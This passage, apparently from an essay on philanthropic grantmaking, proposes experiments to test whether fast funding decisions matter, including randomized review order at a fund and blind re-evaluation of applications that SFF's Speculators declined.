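Neither comparison isolates the effect of speed. A fund with a backlog could isolate it by reviewing equally urgent applications in random order. The average wait would stay the same, and a year later the fund could compare how many people in the early and late halves had withdrawn or taken another job. With 30 people in each half, it would probably notice if waiting raised the drop-out rate from 5% to 33%. EA Funds could learn something similar from its 2025 payment pause by comparing grantees who finished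 their paperwork just before the June deadline with those who just missed it, though the first group may be better organized.

### Checking Speculation Grants against the round

SFF already compares quick decisions with slow ones when the S-process adjusts Speculators' budgets. Outsiders can't see the full comparison because the published figures leave out organizations that got early money but no recommendation. SFF could fix this by listing every Speculation Grant from a given year with its later valuation, including grants valued at zero.

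The comparison would still miss good projects that the Speculators passed over, because those projects rarely reach the slow process. SFF could put 20 randomly chosen applications that Speculators had not funded into the next round, without telling evaluators which applicants had early money. If evaluators recommended 5 of the 20, the fast route would be screening out good projects before evaluators could consider them.
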